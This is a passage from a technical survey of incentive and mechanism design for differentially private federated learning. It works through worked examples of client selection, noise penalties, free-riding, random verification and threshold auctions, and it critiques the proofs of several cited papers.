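QI-DPFL, the earlier mechanism by Yuan and Wang, starts by selecting clients. Each client sends the server the share of each label in its data. The server adds up the absolute differences between these shares and those of the whole population, and this sum is called the Earth Mover's Distance. If 10% of all patients develop sepsis but 30% of one hospital's patients do, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The server excludes clients whose distance exceeds a threshold. It then announces a reward R_t for each round,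 and the remaining clients choose their budgets for that round.

The selection stage raises two concerns for a hospital. The hospital sends its label shares without noise, so the privacy budget does not cover them. A threshold below 0.4 would also exclude the hospital that sees the most sepsis, whose records may be the most useful.

In each round the clients play Hu and Gong's contest. Yuan and Wang derive the same budget formula but leave out the rule for who takes part. With all four clients from the example, the formula gives client 4 an impossible budget of −1.83. So the server must first drop clients whose cost rate is too high, and the theorem holds only for the rest. Yuan and Wang also assume that the server knows every cost rate.

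Yuan and Wang's server minimises a weighted sum of the accuracy loss and the payments, discounting later payments by a factor π per round. If the cost rates stay constant, the best reward grows by a factor of 1/√π per round. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with 80 rounds and π = 0.9664, the last reward is 3.9 times the first. This rise comes entirely from the discounting, because the accuracy term gives every round the same weight. With π = 1 the reward would stay constant. Yuan and Wang instead attribute the rise to the server's need for better data near the end.

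FEDBUD gives a better reason to pay more in later rounds. Its convergence bound gives less weight to noise from earlier rounds, so the server gains more from low noise near the end.

In each round of FEDBUD, the server announces a payment R, and each client chooses both the number of records it uses, m_i, and its privacy budget, ε_i. It receives a share of R proportional to ln(m_iε_i) and bears the cost a_im_i² + v_iε_i², where a_i is its cost rate for computing. M is now the sum of all the clients' logarithms. With M given, the best choices are

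m_i = √(R/(2M(a_i + Q_i))) and ε_i = √(R/(2M(v_i + Z_i)))

The terms Q_i and Z_i are the virtual queues for the client's long-term limits on computing and privacy loss. Suppose a client may use 100 units of computing per round on average. If it uses 120 in one round, its computing queue grows by 20, which acts like a higher cost rate in the next round. The queue shrinks when the client uses less than 100. The client therefore doesn't have to predict future rewards, though it may exceed its limits slightly.

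Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, a client's choice of noise depends on its computing cost only through R and M. Clients in Liu and Wang's model choose data and noise at the same time but have no reason to trade one off against the other.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 100 rounds, and compared the equilibrium only with constant and random choices. After 50 to 60 rounds, the choices settled at about 40 records and ε ≈ 20.7 per round, for a payment of about 76,300. The equilibrium gave the server its lowest cost and the clients their highest utility. Liu and Wang report the remaining training loss instead of test accuracy:

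| Server's weight on payments | Total payment (millions) | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 398.8 | 0.001337 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 78.4 | 0.001347 |
| 10 × 10⁻¹¹ | 38.2 | 0.001354 |

Cutting the payment by 90% raised the loss by only 1.3%. The clients' data had almost no protection at these settings. Taken at face value, ε = 20.7 allows one record to make an outcome about a billion times as likely, and this ε applies to every round. The experiment confirms the equilibrium formulas but does not test the case where clients add enough noise to protect their data.

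Yuan and Wang tested QI-DPFL on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. They compared it with ordinary training with and without noise, training with selection but no noise, and two other reward rules, the largest possible reward and a random one. They plot the accuracies but don't give numbers. QI-DPFL came close to training with selection and no noise, and it matched the accuracy of the largest reward at a lower cost. It also beat noisy training without selection, especially with uneven data, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the reward.

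### Choosing clients more often if they add less noise

A server can reward clients that add less noise by making them more likely to be chosen. In each round of FedPCS, the server sets a price R_t per unit of privacy budget, and each client adjusts its budget. The server then draws K of the N clients, and only those clients earn anything. Client i's probability in each draw is its share of the total budget, x_i = ρ_i/(ρ_1 + … + ρ_N). With 100 clients and 20 draws, a client with an average budget has an 18% chance of taking part, compared with 33% for a client with twice that budget and 10% for one with half of it.

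Each client can only set its new privacy budget to a weighted mix of its old budget and the average of all clients' budgets, and it chooses the weights. Yuan and Wang work backwards from the last round to find the best weights. The weight on the client's own budget is proportional to that budget's distance from the average and to the value of extra budget in later rounds. It is inversely proportional to the client's cost of adjusting and to its chance of taking part. Clients cannot know the average directly, so they use the mean-field estimate.

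Yuan and Wang also claim that random sampling, where every client is equally likely to be chosen, can have an arbitrarily large price of anarchy. This is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium, where they measure welfare as the sum of R_tρ_i − v_iρ_i² over clients and rounds. They argue that selfish clients reduce their budgets to the lowest value allowed, ρ_L. Welfare is then at most NRρ_L per round, so the ratio grows without limit as ρ_L approaches zero.

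The proof assumes this race to the bottom instead of deriving it. Under random sampling, a client's payoff depends only on its own budget. The best budget is R/(2v_i), which also gives the highest welfare, so random sampling has a price of anarchy of 1 in this model if clients can choose freely. With R = 1 and v_i = 0.5, a client earns 0.5 at a budget of 1 and only 0.01 at a budget of 0.01, so it would not stay at 0.01. The rule for adjusting budgets does not lead to the minimum either, because it mixes the old budget with the average, and that mixture can never be below the lowest budget of the previous round.

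The proof for FedPCS assumes the opposite, that all clients raise their budgets to the highest value allowed. At the experiments' limit of 12, the same client would lose 60 per round. Competition for places raises budgets by much less. With 100 identical clients, 20 draws and no cost of adjusting, each client chooses a budget about 31% above R/(2v_i). Compared with random sampling, its payoff when chosen is 10% lower and its noise variance is 24% lower. The server benefits, while the clients lose because their payoff here doesn't include the accuracy of the model.

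If clients keep their budgets fixed, FedPCS can increase the noise in the model. The server divides each update by the client's probability x_i of being chosen, so clients with a lower probability count for more when they take part. This keeps the model unbiased but amplifies the noisiest updates. For two clients with equal data and budgets of 1 and 3, the noise term that depends on sampling in Yuan and Wang's convergence bound is two thirds larger under FedPCS than under random sampling. Any gain has to come from clients raising their budgets to be chosen more often.

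There were gains in the experiments, which used 100 clients and six image datasets, with data distributed either identically or unevenly across clients. The baselines were random sampling and three methods that ignore privacy noise. One favours clients with large updates, one balances the classes, and the strongest, DELTA, favours clients whose data are varied and informative. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for uneven data when the server draws 20 clients per round.

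| Dataset | Random sampling | DELTA | FedPCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.8 | 80.3 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.6 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.9 | 64.0 | 65.7 |

When the server draws 80 clients, FedPCS's lead over random sampling shrinks from 10.6 to 5.5 points on Fashion-MNIST and from 6.0 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100, because most clients then take part anyway. Yuan and Wang also found that the clients' budgets were highly correlated under FedPCS, which they interpreted as clients balancing their own profit against the model's performance. The adjustment rule pulls every budget towards the average, so it would produce some of this correlation whatever the clients wanted.

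In an extension, the server must keep the chosen clients' total budget below a cap that changes over time. It finds the best budget per client, then draws as many clients as the cap allows. When Yuan and Wang lowered the cap from 700 to 300 during training, the server drew fewer and fewer clients.

### When one client's low noise exposes another

So far we have assumed that a client's noise affects only that client's privacy. But if a patient visits two hospitals that use privacy budgets of 0.5 and 2, the patient's total privacy loss is 2.5, and the more careful hospital cannot reduce the 2 that comes from the other. Relatives who share genes, or friends who share habits, can expose each other in a similar way. Economists call such side effects externalities.

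Lin and Wang (2025), in *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks*, model this as a network in which risk spreads from friend to friend and weakens with each step. Client i's total risk is s_i = ρ_i + αE_i, where E_i is a weighted sum of the other clients' budgets and α measures how much outside exposure counts. The server pays r per unit of budget, and the client's privacy cost is a_is_i² + b_is_i. Its best response is

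ρ_i = (r − b_i)/(2a_i) − αE_i

A client that others expose more therefore adds more noise, until its total risk returns to the level it wanted. The client cannot observe E_i, so a mean-field estimate replaces it. Lin and Wang prove that repeating the calculation leads to a single fixed point if the links are weak enough.

They also claim that the price of anarchy approaches 1 as this estimate becomes exact, which contradicts their own welfare formula. Even when a client knows exactly how much the others expose it, it still ignores how much it exposes them. Suppose two clients have a_i = b_i = 1, r = 3, and each bears 10% of the other's budget. In equilibrium, both choose a budget of 0.91 and have a payoff of 0.73, but with budgets of 0.79 both would have 0.75. If each instead bears 50% of the other's budget, the equilibrium payoff is zero, while budgets half as large would give each client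 0.25, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

The experiments used five image datasets and random artificial networks instead of measured social ties. With 20 clients, Lin and Wang's method was between 0.02 and 1.16 percentage points less accurate than training in which clients ignored the links. The formula predicts a small loss, because clients who notice their exposure add more noise. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the method reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 59.8% with a fixed budget for everyone and 41.2% with SARDA, an earlier auction that accounts for only direct links.

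### Does noise on the model collapse to zero?

The mechanisms above use a mean-field estimate to simplify a game with a finite number of clients. In *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, Zhao and Chen instead start with an infinite population. Each client has a type β, its weight on privacy, and responds to the population's average by choosing a noise strength ε from a short list. They prove that this game has an equilibrium.

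Their ε works in the opposite direction from a privacy budget, so a larger value means more noise. The client lets its data points drift at random while pulling them towards a common bell curve, rather than adding noise to an update once. If this process is strong enough, each step brings the possible outcomes for two datasets that differ in one client's data closer together, and the bound on privacy loss shrinks exponentially. In ordinary accounting, by contrast, the loss adds up over rounds. The bound applies to the distribution after the last step, so anything a client sends earlier has less protection. If each unit of ε reduces a client's accuracy by the same amount, its best ε rises with the logarithm of β, so each doubling of β raises it by the same amount.

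Zhao and Chen restrict their game to noise that acts on the data or gradients because, they argue, noise on the model itself would vanish in equilibrium. In that alternative, client k chooses both its trained model w_k and a perturbation δ_k, the server averages the sums w_k + δ_k, and the client minimises

L_k(w) − β_k‖δ_k‖²

where w is the averaged model and L_k the client's loss. Changing w_k and changing δ_k affect w in exactly the same way. If the client has already chosen the best w_k, a small change in w no longer affects its loss. Only the privacy term is left, and its slope is zero only at δ_k = 0.

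But a point with zero slope is not always the best one, as the formula for inverse-variance weights showed earlier. Here δ_k = 0 is the client's worst choice, because the privacy term rewards large perturbations. The client could make δ_k as large as it liked and subtract the same amount from w_k, which would leave the average unchanged and lower the client's cost without limit. The game therefore has no equilibrium. The client also gains no real privacy, because it uploads exactly what it would have uploaded without a perturbation.

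The problem arises because the client chooses the exact perturbation. In Hong and Duan's game, a client chooses only the size of the noise, σ_i, and cannot cancel the random numbers it draws. The 16 unpaid hospitals in the earlier example add noise to their finished updates, and their equilibrium is σ = 8 rather than zero.

### What happens to the clients who want the most privacy

*JSAM* calls clients with very strict privacy demands privacy stragglers and concludes that the server should often leave them out. Its mechanism settles everything before training, because a client's noise has to match the number of times it will take part. Clients first report their cost rates. The server then fixes each client's selection probability p_k, its privacy budget ε_k and a single payment for the whole of training. It minimises a weighted sum of the payments and a bound on the training loss, which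 has the form

B + √(B² + noise term)

Here B is the bias, the sum of the absolute differences between the clients' selection probabilities and equal probabilities. For a given total payment, the best privacy budget ε_k is proportional to p_k^(2/3)/v_k^(1/3), where v_k is client k's cost rate plus a surcharge that keeps clients reporting honestly. The server therefore spends an amount proportional to (p_kv_k)^(2/3) on client k.

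Suppose nine of ten clients have v_k = 1 and the tenth has v_k = 27. If the server selects all ten equally often, the tenth receives half of the total payment, since 27^(2/3) = 9. If the server instead gives the tenth client's place to one of the others, the noise error (the square root of the noise term) falls by 61% for the same total payment, but the bias rises from 0 to 0.2. Dropping the client lowers the bound if the original noise error was above about 0.47. With five clients instead of ten, the bias is 0.4 and the noise error would have to exceed 0.84. Since the noise error falls as the server spends more, a server with a large budget keeps every client, and a small federation has more reason to do so.

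Xu and colleagues' earlier selection rule uses almost the same bound as *JSAM* but never excludes a client. The rules differ because *JSAM* makes the server pay for privacy budgets. When budgets are fixed in advance, including a strict client in very few rounds adds almost no noise and still reduces the bias. When the server has to buy the budget, even a small role is expensive, because (p_kv_k)^(2/3) rises steeply from zero. This assumes that the privacy cost is proportional to ε. As in the unpaid game, a convex cost would make small contributions cheap and give the server a reason to keep strict clients.

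Under *JSAM*'s theorem, the client with the lowest privacy cost gets all the places of the excluded clients. The middle clients keep the equal share 1/N, and one client at the threshold gets at most that. In one experiment with 100 clients, the server selected 27 clients when it spent 1.32 and 41 when it spent 3.45. By the theorem, the client with the lowest privacy cost would fill about 74% of the places in the first case and 60% in the second, so the model would learn mainly from the one client that minds privacy least.

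The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round for 1,000 rounds. When the server spent little, *JSAM* was up to 15% more accurate than equal selection. When it spent a lot, the lead almost disappeared, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Method | Total payment | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JSAM* | 591 | 77.4% | 50.1% |
| Equal selection | 591 | 77.5% | 48.6% |
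| Only the 50 cheapest clients | 341 | 75.4% | 48.8% |
| *JSAM* with known cost rates | 418 | 77.7% | 44.3% |

With very uneven data, the version with known cost rates came last. Its lower payment may explain part of this, but the paper attributes similar reversals to the randomness of the noise, so differences of one or two points in that column mean little. Another baseline, which chose the clients with the highest losses, reached only 64.5% with similar data.

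The simulations also leave out the case that matters most for hospitals, where the clients that demand the most privacy also have unusual data. They draw each client's cost rate at random, independently of its data. An HIV clinic, however, may demand the most privacy because of the patients it treats, and no other member's records can replace theirs. *JSAM*'s bias term would not reflect the loss of such a clinic, because dropping any client adds the same 2/N whether or not its patients are typical. QI-DPFL measures how unusual a client's data are, but uses the result to exclude the unusual clients. FedPCS keeps strict clients and corrects for choosing them rarely, but this amplifies their noise. *JSAM* leaves correlated data and fairness between clients to future work.

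## What can a server do when it cannot observe the noise?

The payments described so far work only if clients add the noise they agreed to. In Hu and Gong's contest with a reward of 10, client 1 receives 5.56 for a privacy budget of 2.47. If it then doubles its noise, its privacy cost falls from 2.47 to 0.62 and its utility rises from 3.09 to 4.94. As it adds more noise, its utility approaches the full 5.56.

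The server can't tell from a single upload how much noise a client added, because it can't separate the noise from the true update. Many designs don't address this problem. In *Trade Privacy for Utility* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023), clients sign contracts that fix a payment and a noise level, and the server pays when training ends, but the game has no step in which the server checks the noise.

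### A penalty for distance from the average

Hong and Duan use the other clients as a yardstick. After each round, the server charges client i

P_i = β(w̃_i − w̄)² − q

where w̃_i is the client's upload, w̄ is the plain average of all uploads, β is a penalty coefficient and q is a refund fixed in advance.

Suppose the clients' true updates are all the same. The distance w̃_i − w̄ then contains only noise. Client i's own noise enters with the factor (N − 1)/N, because it also pulls the average towards itself, and every other client's noise enters with the factor 1/N. Since the clients draw their noise independently, the expected squared distance is

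((N − 1)/N)² σ_i² + (sum of the others' σ_j²)/N²

Only the first part of the expected payment depends on client i's choice, and it rises with σ_i², so a client that adds more noise can expect to pay more even though the server never learns σ_i. The other clients' noise makes the average a poor benchmark, but it adds the same expected amount to client i's payment whatever client i does.

In the earlier example of 16 identical clients with equal weights, a charge of 0.117 per unit of noise led each client to choose σ = 2, the best level for the group. The penalty must therefore have a slope of 0.117 at σ_i = 2. Its slope is 2β(15/16)²σ_i, or 3.52β at that point, so β must be 1/30. The expected squared distance is then 3.75, and each client expects to pay 0.125. The server sets q = 0.125, so on average nobody gains or loses money.

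The table shows one client's expected cost when the other 15 choose σ = 2.

| Client's σ | Cost before penalty | Expected penalty | Cost after penalty and refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.037 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.271 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.477 | 0.749 |
| 8 | 0.410 | 1.883 | 2.168 |

The penalty makes σ = 2 the client's best choice, whereas without it the client would raise its noise to about 5.3. The same β also works when the weights depend on the noise clients actually add. Unlimited noise was attractive in that case, but it would now bring an unlimited penalty, and σ = 2 for everyone is the only equilibrium.

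Two of Hong and Duan's formulas need correcting. In this example, their definition of the penalty would refund 30 to each client instead of 0.125, and the server would have to pay the difference. Their second mechanism's rule, refunding the average expected penalty, gives 0.125. Their formula for β gives 1/30 for identical clients, but it fails when clients differ because it gives them all nearly the same coefficient. With eight clients at α = 0.25 and eight at α = 0.75, it gives 0.0025 for all 16. To choose the noise levels that Hong and Duan call optimal, the first group needs a coefficient of 0.0012 and the second needs 0.106. The formula gives these values if we replace α_j with α_i in the numerator and take σ_i³ in the denominator to refer to client i alone.

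With a single parameter, the standard deviation of a client's penalty is 0.18, which is more than its average. With 1,000 parameters and β divided by 1,000, the standard deviation is only about 4.5% of the average. For a large model, the server can therefore estimate the noise level quite accurately from the squared distance, as long as the clients' true updates agree.

The refund also balances the budget only on average. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) uses the same squared distance but divides each client's penalty among the others, so the payments always sum to zero. A client's noise then also slightly raises the others' penalties, and the client receives a share of those. In the 16-client example, the coefficient would have to rise from 0.0333 to 0.0335 to offset this.

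### When clients also hide how much they value privacy

The server needs each client's sensitivity α_i to calculate β. Hong and Duan extend the penalty to clients who keep α_i private. Each client has either a low value, α_L, with probability η, or a high value, α_H. Everyone knows these values and probabilities, but only the client knows which value it has. It reports one of the two, and the report determines its weight in the average and its penalty coefficient. It also earns a reward:

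reward = r_L · p(n) for reporting α_L, or r_H · p(n) for reporting α_H

Here n is the number of clients that reported α_L, and p(n) is the probability that exactly n of the N clients actually have that value. If three quarters of clients normally have a low sensitivity but every client reports a high one, p(n) and every client's reward are almost zero.

To show that their mechanism is truthful, Hong and Duan compare three cases: all clients report the same type, all report the opposite of their type, and all tell the truth. In each case, clients of the same type act alike. The comparison omits the case where one client lies alone, but a Nash equilibrium requires that no client gain by doing so. They argue that misreporting cannot benefit a client because others of the same type would also misreport, lowering everyone's reward, but a client that decides alone has no reason to expect the others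 to follow.

The reward changes much more when all clients lie than when only one does. With 16 clients and η = 0.75, the expected p(n) for an honest client with a low sensitivity is 0.164. It falls to about 0.001 if all clients swap their reports, but only to 0.157 if that client lies alone. A lone lie by a client with a high sensitivity raises its expected p(n) from 0.157 to 0.164, because the lie makes the reports look more typical. At η = 0.5, even a complete swap leaves the expected p(n) unchanged, and Hong and Duan's formulas for r_L and r_H divide by zero.

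Changing r_L and r_H cannot solve the problem either. In the group with eight clients of each type, Hong and Duan's optimum requires α_iσ_i to be the same for everyone, so it assigns σ = 4.73 to clients with α = 0.25 and σ = 1.58 to clients with α = 0.75. Suppose one client with α = 0.75 reports 0.25 and adds noise of 4.73. Its expected penalty, reward and refund are then the same as those of an honest client with α = 0.25. Its privacy loss falls by 0.75 × (1/1.58 − 1/4.73), or 0.32, while the slightly worse model reduces its payoff by less than 0.01. To keep it honest, the net payment for reporting 0.75 must exceed that for reporting 0.25 by at least 0.31.

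A client with α = 0.25 that reports 0.75 loses only 0.11 in privacy and gains 0.02 in accuracy, so any reward advantage above about 0.09 would tempt it to lie. No advantage can be both above 0.31 and below 0.09, so at least one type gains if it alone lies.

This obstacle arises because, under Hong and Duan's weights, the clients who care most about privacy have to choose the noise levels that give up the most privacy. With equal weights, the best noise level rises with α_i, so the obstacle disappears.

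Hong and Duan simulated the scheme with 100 clients over 30 rounds, with sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.75. Each client had 1,000 training and 1,000 test images from MNIST, and together they trained a linear classifier to sort the images into two classes. The total cost to all clients was highest when η was close to 0.5, with or without payments, and the payments also lowered it most there. In another simulation, in which the server knew the sensitivities, the total cost without payments rose substantially as the clients' sensitivities became more varied, and the penalty kept it lower. Because these results are total costs, they do not show whether a single client could do better by lying.

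### Clients with unusual data

The penalty counts any distance from the average as noise. Suppose one of the 16 hospitals treats unusual patients, and its true update lies 3 away from the average. Its expected penalty is 9/30, or 0.3, higher in every round, although it adds no more noise than the others. This raises its cost from 0.50 to about 0.80, which is still less than the 1.06 that each client bears without payments. But a hospital more than about 4.1 away from the average would be better off without the penalty.

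The extra charge does not change how much noise the hospital wants to add, because its data adds the same distance regardless of the noise. But the charge gives the hospital a reason to change the update itself. If the hospital moves its upload halfway towards the average, it saves 0.225, and the model learns less about its patients.

How much a penalty affects honest clients depends on how different the clients are. Dorner and colleagues tested their penalty on FeMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client. In each of 10,650 steps, the server drew three writers at random. A third of all writers could add noise, and with a large enough penalty their best choice was to add almost none. When everyone was honest, 90% of writers were penalized less than 0.006 on average, even with a penalty four times as large as the one that deterred heavy noise. That heavy noise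 would have raised the model's loss by 0.042. Honest writers were therefore penalized little despite their different handwriting, but patient populations may differ much more than handwriting does.

The aim of this penalty also differs from Hong and Duan's. Dorner and colleagues study competitors who place no value on privacy and add noise to damage each other's models, so a larger penalty is always safer. When clients do value privacy, the penalty can be too large. If β in the 16-client example were ten times as high, each client would choose σ = 0.94 and have a cost of 0.65 instead of 0.50.

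*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) avoids the comparison with the average and shows that clients with different data have a motive of their own to distort updates. In one example, four clients choose a single number x, and the first client's loss is lowest at x = 0. Honest training gives x = 1.25. If the first client triples its gradient, x falls to 0.94 and that client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's loss rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

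Their remedy is a charge on the size of an update:

payment = C × (squared length of own update − average squared length of the others' updates)

Noise and exaggeration both lengthen an update and so raise the payment. A hospital pays nothing extra for an update that points in an unusual direction if the update's length is typical. Chakarov and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, a client does best by staying close to honest reporting when the others are honest. If the differences between clients stay within fixed limits, each client's total payment is at most proportional to 1/N. In experiments with three clients on images, tweets and text by Shakespeare, the charge removed the gain from exaggerating, although on the tweets that gain was small even without the charge.

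The proof assumes that clients never shrink their updates. Without this assumption, the charge can end up paying a client for shrinking its update. Suppose every honest update has a true length of 1 and the 16 clients add noise of σ = 2 in one parameter. C must be 0.029 for σ = 2 to be the best choice. An honest client then expects to pay nothing on balance, but a client that sends a zero would receive 0.146.

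### Clients that return the server's model

A client that sends back the server's last model unchanged reveals nothing about its data and still receives the next model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi call this plain free-riding in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020). They prove that, on average, training still converges to the model the honest clients would have produced without the free-rider, so the free-rider loses almost nothing by doing no work.

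Hong and Duan's penalty barely affects such a client. If the true update in the 16-client example is close to zero, the copier's expected penalty is only 0.008, because its upload differs from the average only by the other clients' noise. The copier receives the usual refund of 0.125 and has no privacy loss. Its total cost is 0.125, a quarter of an honest client's 0.50.

Copying benefits a client unless the true update in a round is larger than about 3.6, almost twice the noise level. True updates usually shrink as training converges, so copying is most attractive in late rounds. If all 16 clients copied, no client would incur a penalty and the model would never change. Hong and Duan's cost function counts only noise as error, so this model would have zero error under it.

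The proofs exclude this behaviour. In Hong and Duan's game, a client can choose its noise and its report but not the content of its update. Dorner and colleagues assume that clients use no knowledge about the right answer beyond their own data, which they say is needed to rule out strategies such as sending the true value. But the server's last model gives every client such knowledge.

A server can spot a client that returns the model unchanged by comparing the upload with the model it sent out. Fraboni and colleagues therefore study free-riders who add Gaussian noise to the copy, scaled to look like the ordinary variation of training, and find that the model still converges. A client with strong privacy protection also sends a model plus Gaussian noise.

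### Estimating the noise

The server can try to estimate each client's noise and use the estimate to set weights or payments, instead of charging for distance. The game in *Privacy Utility Trade Off in Federated LLM Fine Tuning* allows for errors in these estimates.

The data owners in this game train only a small set of parameters, which reduces computation and communication and limits the total noise. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes the trade-off between privacy and accuracy for large language models as poorly understood, since a noise level that works for a small model can badly damage one with billions of parameters.

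The game's equilibrium depends on a bound on how each owner's noise affects the final model. In experiments on real datasets, owners earned more and the server paid less than with existing methods. Free-riding also decreased, and training converged faster.

The game extends the one in Wang and colleagues' *Trade Privacy for Utility*. In that game, each side tries different choices, repeats those with high payoffs, and changes its behaviour faster when it is losing than when it is winning. The server bases each payment on how much noise the client saved the last time, so it has to know this amount. The formula for the client's payoff also mistakenly subtracts a cost proportional to the noise the client adds, although the text describes a cost for the noise it saves. With this formula, clients would remove all their noise even without payment.

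The effect of an estimation error depends on its form. Suppose the server in the 16-client example charges for estimated noise variance instead of distance. If it overestimates every variance by 20%, each client lowers its noise from 2 to 1.89, and its cost rises only from 0.500 to 0.501. If it underestimates every variance by half, each client raises its noise to 2.49, and its cost rises to 0.512. An error that adds a fixed amount to one client's estimate, as unusual data would, doesn't change that client's noise, but it makes the client pay more and may drive it out of the federation.

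Malekmohammadi and colleagues show how a server can get such estimates from the uploads, using the method described earlier that separates a shared pattern from the noise. A client can declare a larger privacy budget than it uses, to get more weight in the average or a larger payment, but their server ignores declared budgets. In one experiment, a client with ε = 0.95 declared false values. Two methods that rely on declared budgets were very vulnerable to this, but the estimates from the uploads were unaffected.

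The estimates improve with the number of parameters, because each parameter gives another sample of the client's noise. For an image model with about 11 million parameters, 200,000 of them were enough to bring the weights close to optimal. *WinFLoRA* uses the same idea for language models and estimates noise from the small sets of parameters that clients upload.

The method needs clients whose data are similar enough that their updates share a pattern, and it needs the noise to be concentrated in a few clients. Strategic clients may not meet the second condition. The 16 identical clients all choose the same noise level, so no group stands out as less noisy. The theory also limits the number of shared patterns to a multiple of n/(ln p)² for n clients and p parameters. For 20 clients and 200,000 parameters, n/(ln p)² is 0.13, so the theory gives little assurance for a small federation, although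 the method worked well in experiments with 20 clients.

Weighting clients by their estimated noise also rewards copying. If one client returned the last model with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 15 honest clients added noise of standard deviation 2, inverse-variance weights would give the copier 96% of the total weight, and the model would hardly change.

### Random checks

A server can also verify that clients trained correctly. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs of training, which clients produce to show that they did so. Producing, sending and checking these proofs in every round is too expensive, so the server checks a random sample of clients. It sets the reward and each client's probability of being checked to make honest training in the client's interest while minimizing its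 own total cost. In experiments on several datasets, this kept costs down without slowing convergence.

The same reasoning applies to noise. In Hu and Gong's contest, client 1 can save at most 2.47 by adding unlimited noise but risks losing a payment of 5.56. If a check always exposes cheating and the server then withholds the payment, the server has to check this client at least 44% of the time to deter cheating. An additional fine of 20 lowers this to about 10%.

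However, checking noise is harder than checking training. A server that saw the client's random numbers could subtract them and recover the exact update, which the noise is meant to hide. So the client would have to prove that it drew its noise from the right distribution without revealing the noise itself. Auricchio and colleagues' scheme verifies training, but a client that trains honestly could still add too much noise afterwards.

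### Scoring updates on test data

The server can pay clients according to how much they improve the model, which does not require observing the noise. *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, by Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, proposes paying each client in proportion to its influence, the amount by which its contribution lowers the model's loss on a set of test data. A client may add noise for privacy and accept a smaller payment.

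Random data earn nothing on average, and neither do data that repeat what the model has already learned. An exact copy of the last model also earns nothing, because it brings no improvement. Richardson and colleagues contrast this with an earlier scheme that let participants earn rewards by copying the existing model. They also subtract a tiny amount from every payment, so a client without real data does better by staying out. Total spending stays proportional to the model's improvement. A client that submits a copy still free-rides, though, because it receives the shared model without contributing to it.

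If the server has reliable test data of its own, and the payments cover the clients' effort, each client does best by being honest whatever the others do. If the clients supply the test data, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for a client if the others are honest too. The server in a hospital federation usually has no patient records, so it has to rely on test data from the hospitals. The choice of test data also affects who earns money, because a hospital with unusual patients will score badly on a test set that contains few patients like them, just as it pays more under Hong and Duan's penalty.

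Comparing clients with each other can also encourage honest sharing without payments. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies participants who pay to collect samples and share them to estimate an average. Simply rewarding large contributions fails because a participant could collect a few samples and invent many similar ones. The paper's mechanism instead gives each participant part of the others' data unchanged and the rest with added noise. It adds more noise the more the participant's own data differ from the others'. Collecting enough data and sharing them honestly is then an equilibrium, with a total cost of at most twice the minimum.

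All such comparisons require enough honest contributions. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) treats this as a central problem when participants differ, because the mechanism must get enough data from everyone to check each participant against the rest without wasting effort. In a federation of three hospitals, the server can check each hospital against only two others.

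### When the server sees only the sum

Most of these checks need each client's upload, which secure aggregation hides. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* describes this kind of encryption as common practice when the noise has to protect a client's entire dataset. Because the server sees only the sum, it cannot measure a client's distance from the average, estimate its noise or score its update. If a client adds five times as much noise as agreed, the sum gets noisier, but the server can't tell which client did it.

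*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) combines secure aggregation with an auction in which clients sell privacy. The paper treats the encryption as separate from the auction. This works for the bids, which clients send openly along with their declared privacy budgets. However, the server then pays for those declared budgets without seeing the individual uploads it could have used to check them.

The clients could also compute the checks under encryption. Hong and Duan's penalty needs only a squared distance, which a joint encrypted calculation could reveal without revealing the upload. Richardson and colleagues point out that a fast approximation of their influence score also suits this kind of calculation. This would make the penalty or the score usable again without exposing individual updates, but it would require more computing and communication in every round. The penalty would still fail to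 distinguish a disguised copy of the last model from an honest update.

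## Can clients be led to report their privacy costs truthfully?

A client can mislead the server by exaggerating its privacy cost rate to get a larger payment, by understating its privacy budget (here, the most privacy loss it is willing to sell) to make privacy scarcer and raise the price, or by adding more noise than the server paid for. A well-designed auction or contract makes honesty about the cost rate a client's best choice, and some designs do the same for the budget, but none makes the client honest about its noise. Hong and Duan's scheme, in which clients report how sensitive they are to privacy, does not ensure even honesty about cost, because a client can gain by lying when the others are truthful.

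### Threshold prices

Suppose five clients have cost rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each can sell a privacy budget of 0.5, and the server wants to buy from three of them. If the server bought from the three clients claiming the lowest rates and paid each its claimed cost, the client with rate 1 could claim 3.9 and still sell, provided the others reported truthfully. It would receive 1.95 for a privacy loss that costs it 0.5.

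A threshold auction also buys from the three lowest claims, but it pays each seller the highest rate the seller could have claimed without losing the sale. Here that rate is 4, the lowest losing claim, so each seller receives 4 × 0.5 = 2. After privacy costs, the three sellers gain 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

The client with rate 3 cannot raise its payment, because any claim below 4 still brings 2. If it claims 4.5, it loses its place to the client with rate 4, along with its gain of 0.5. The client with rate 4 could be selected by claiming 2.5, but the lowest losing claim would then be 3, so it would receive 1.5 for a privacy loss that costs it 2.

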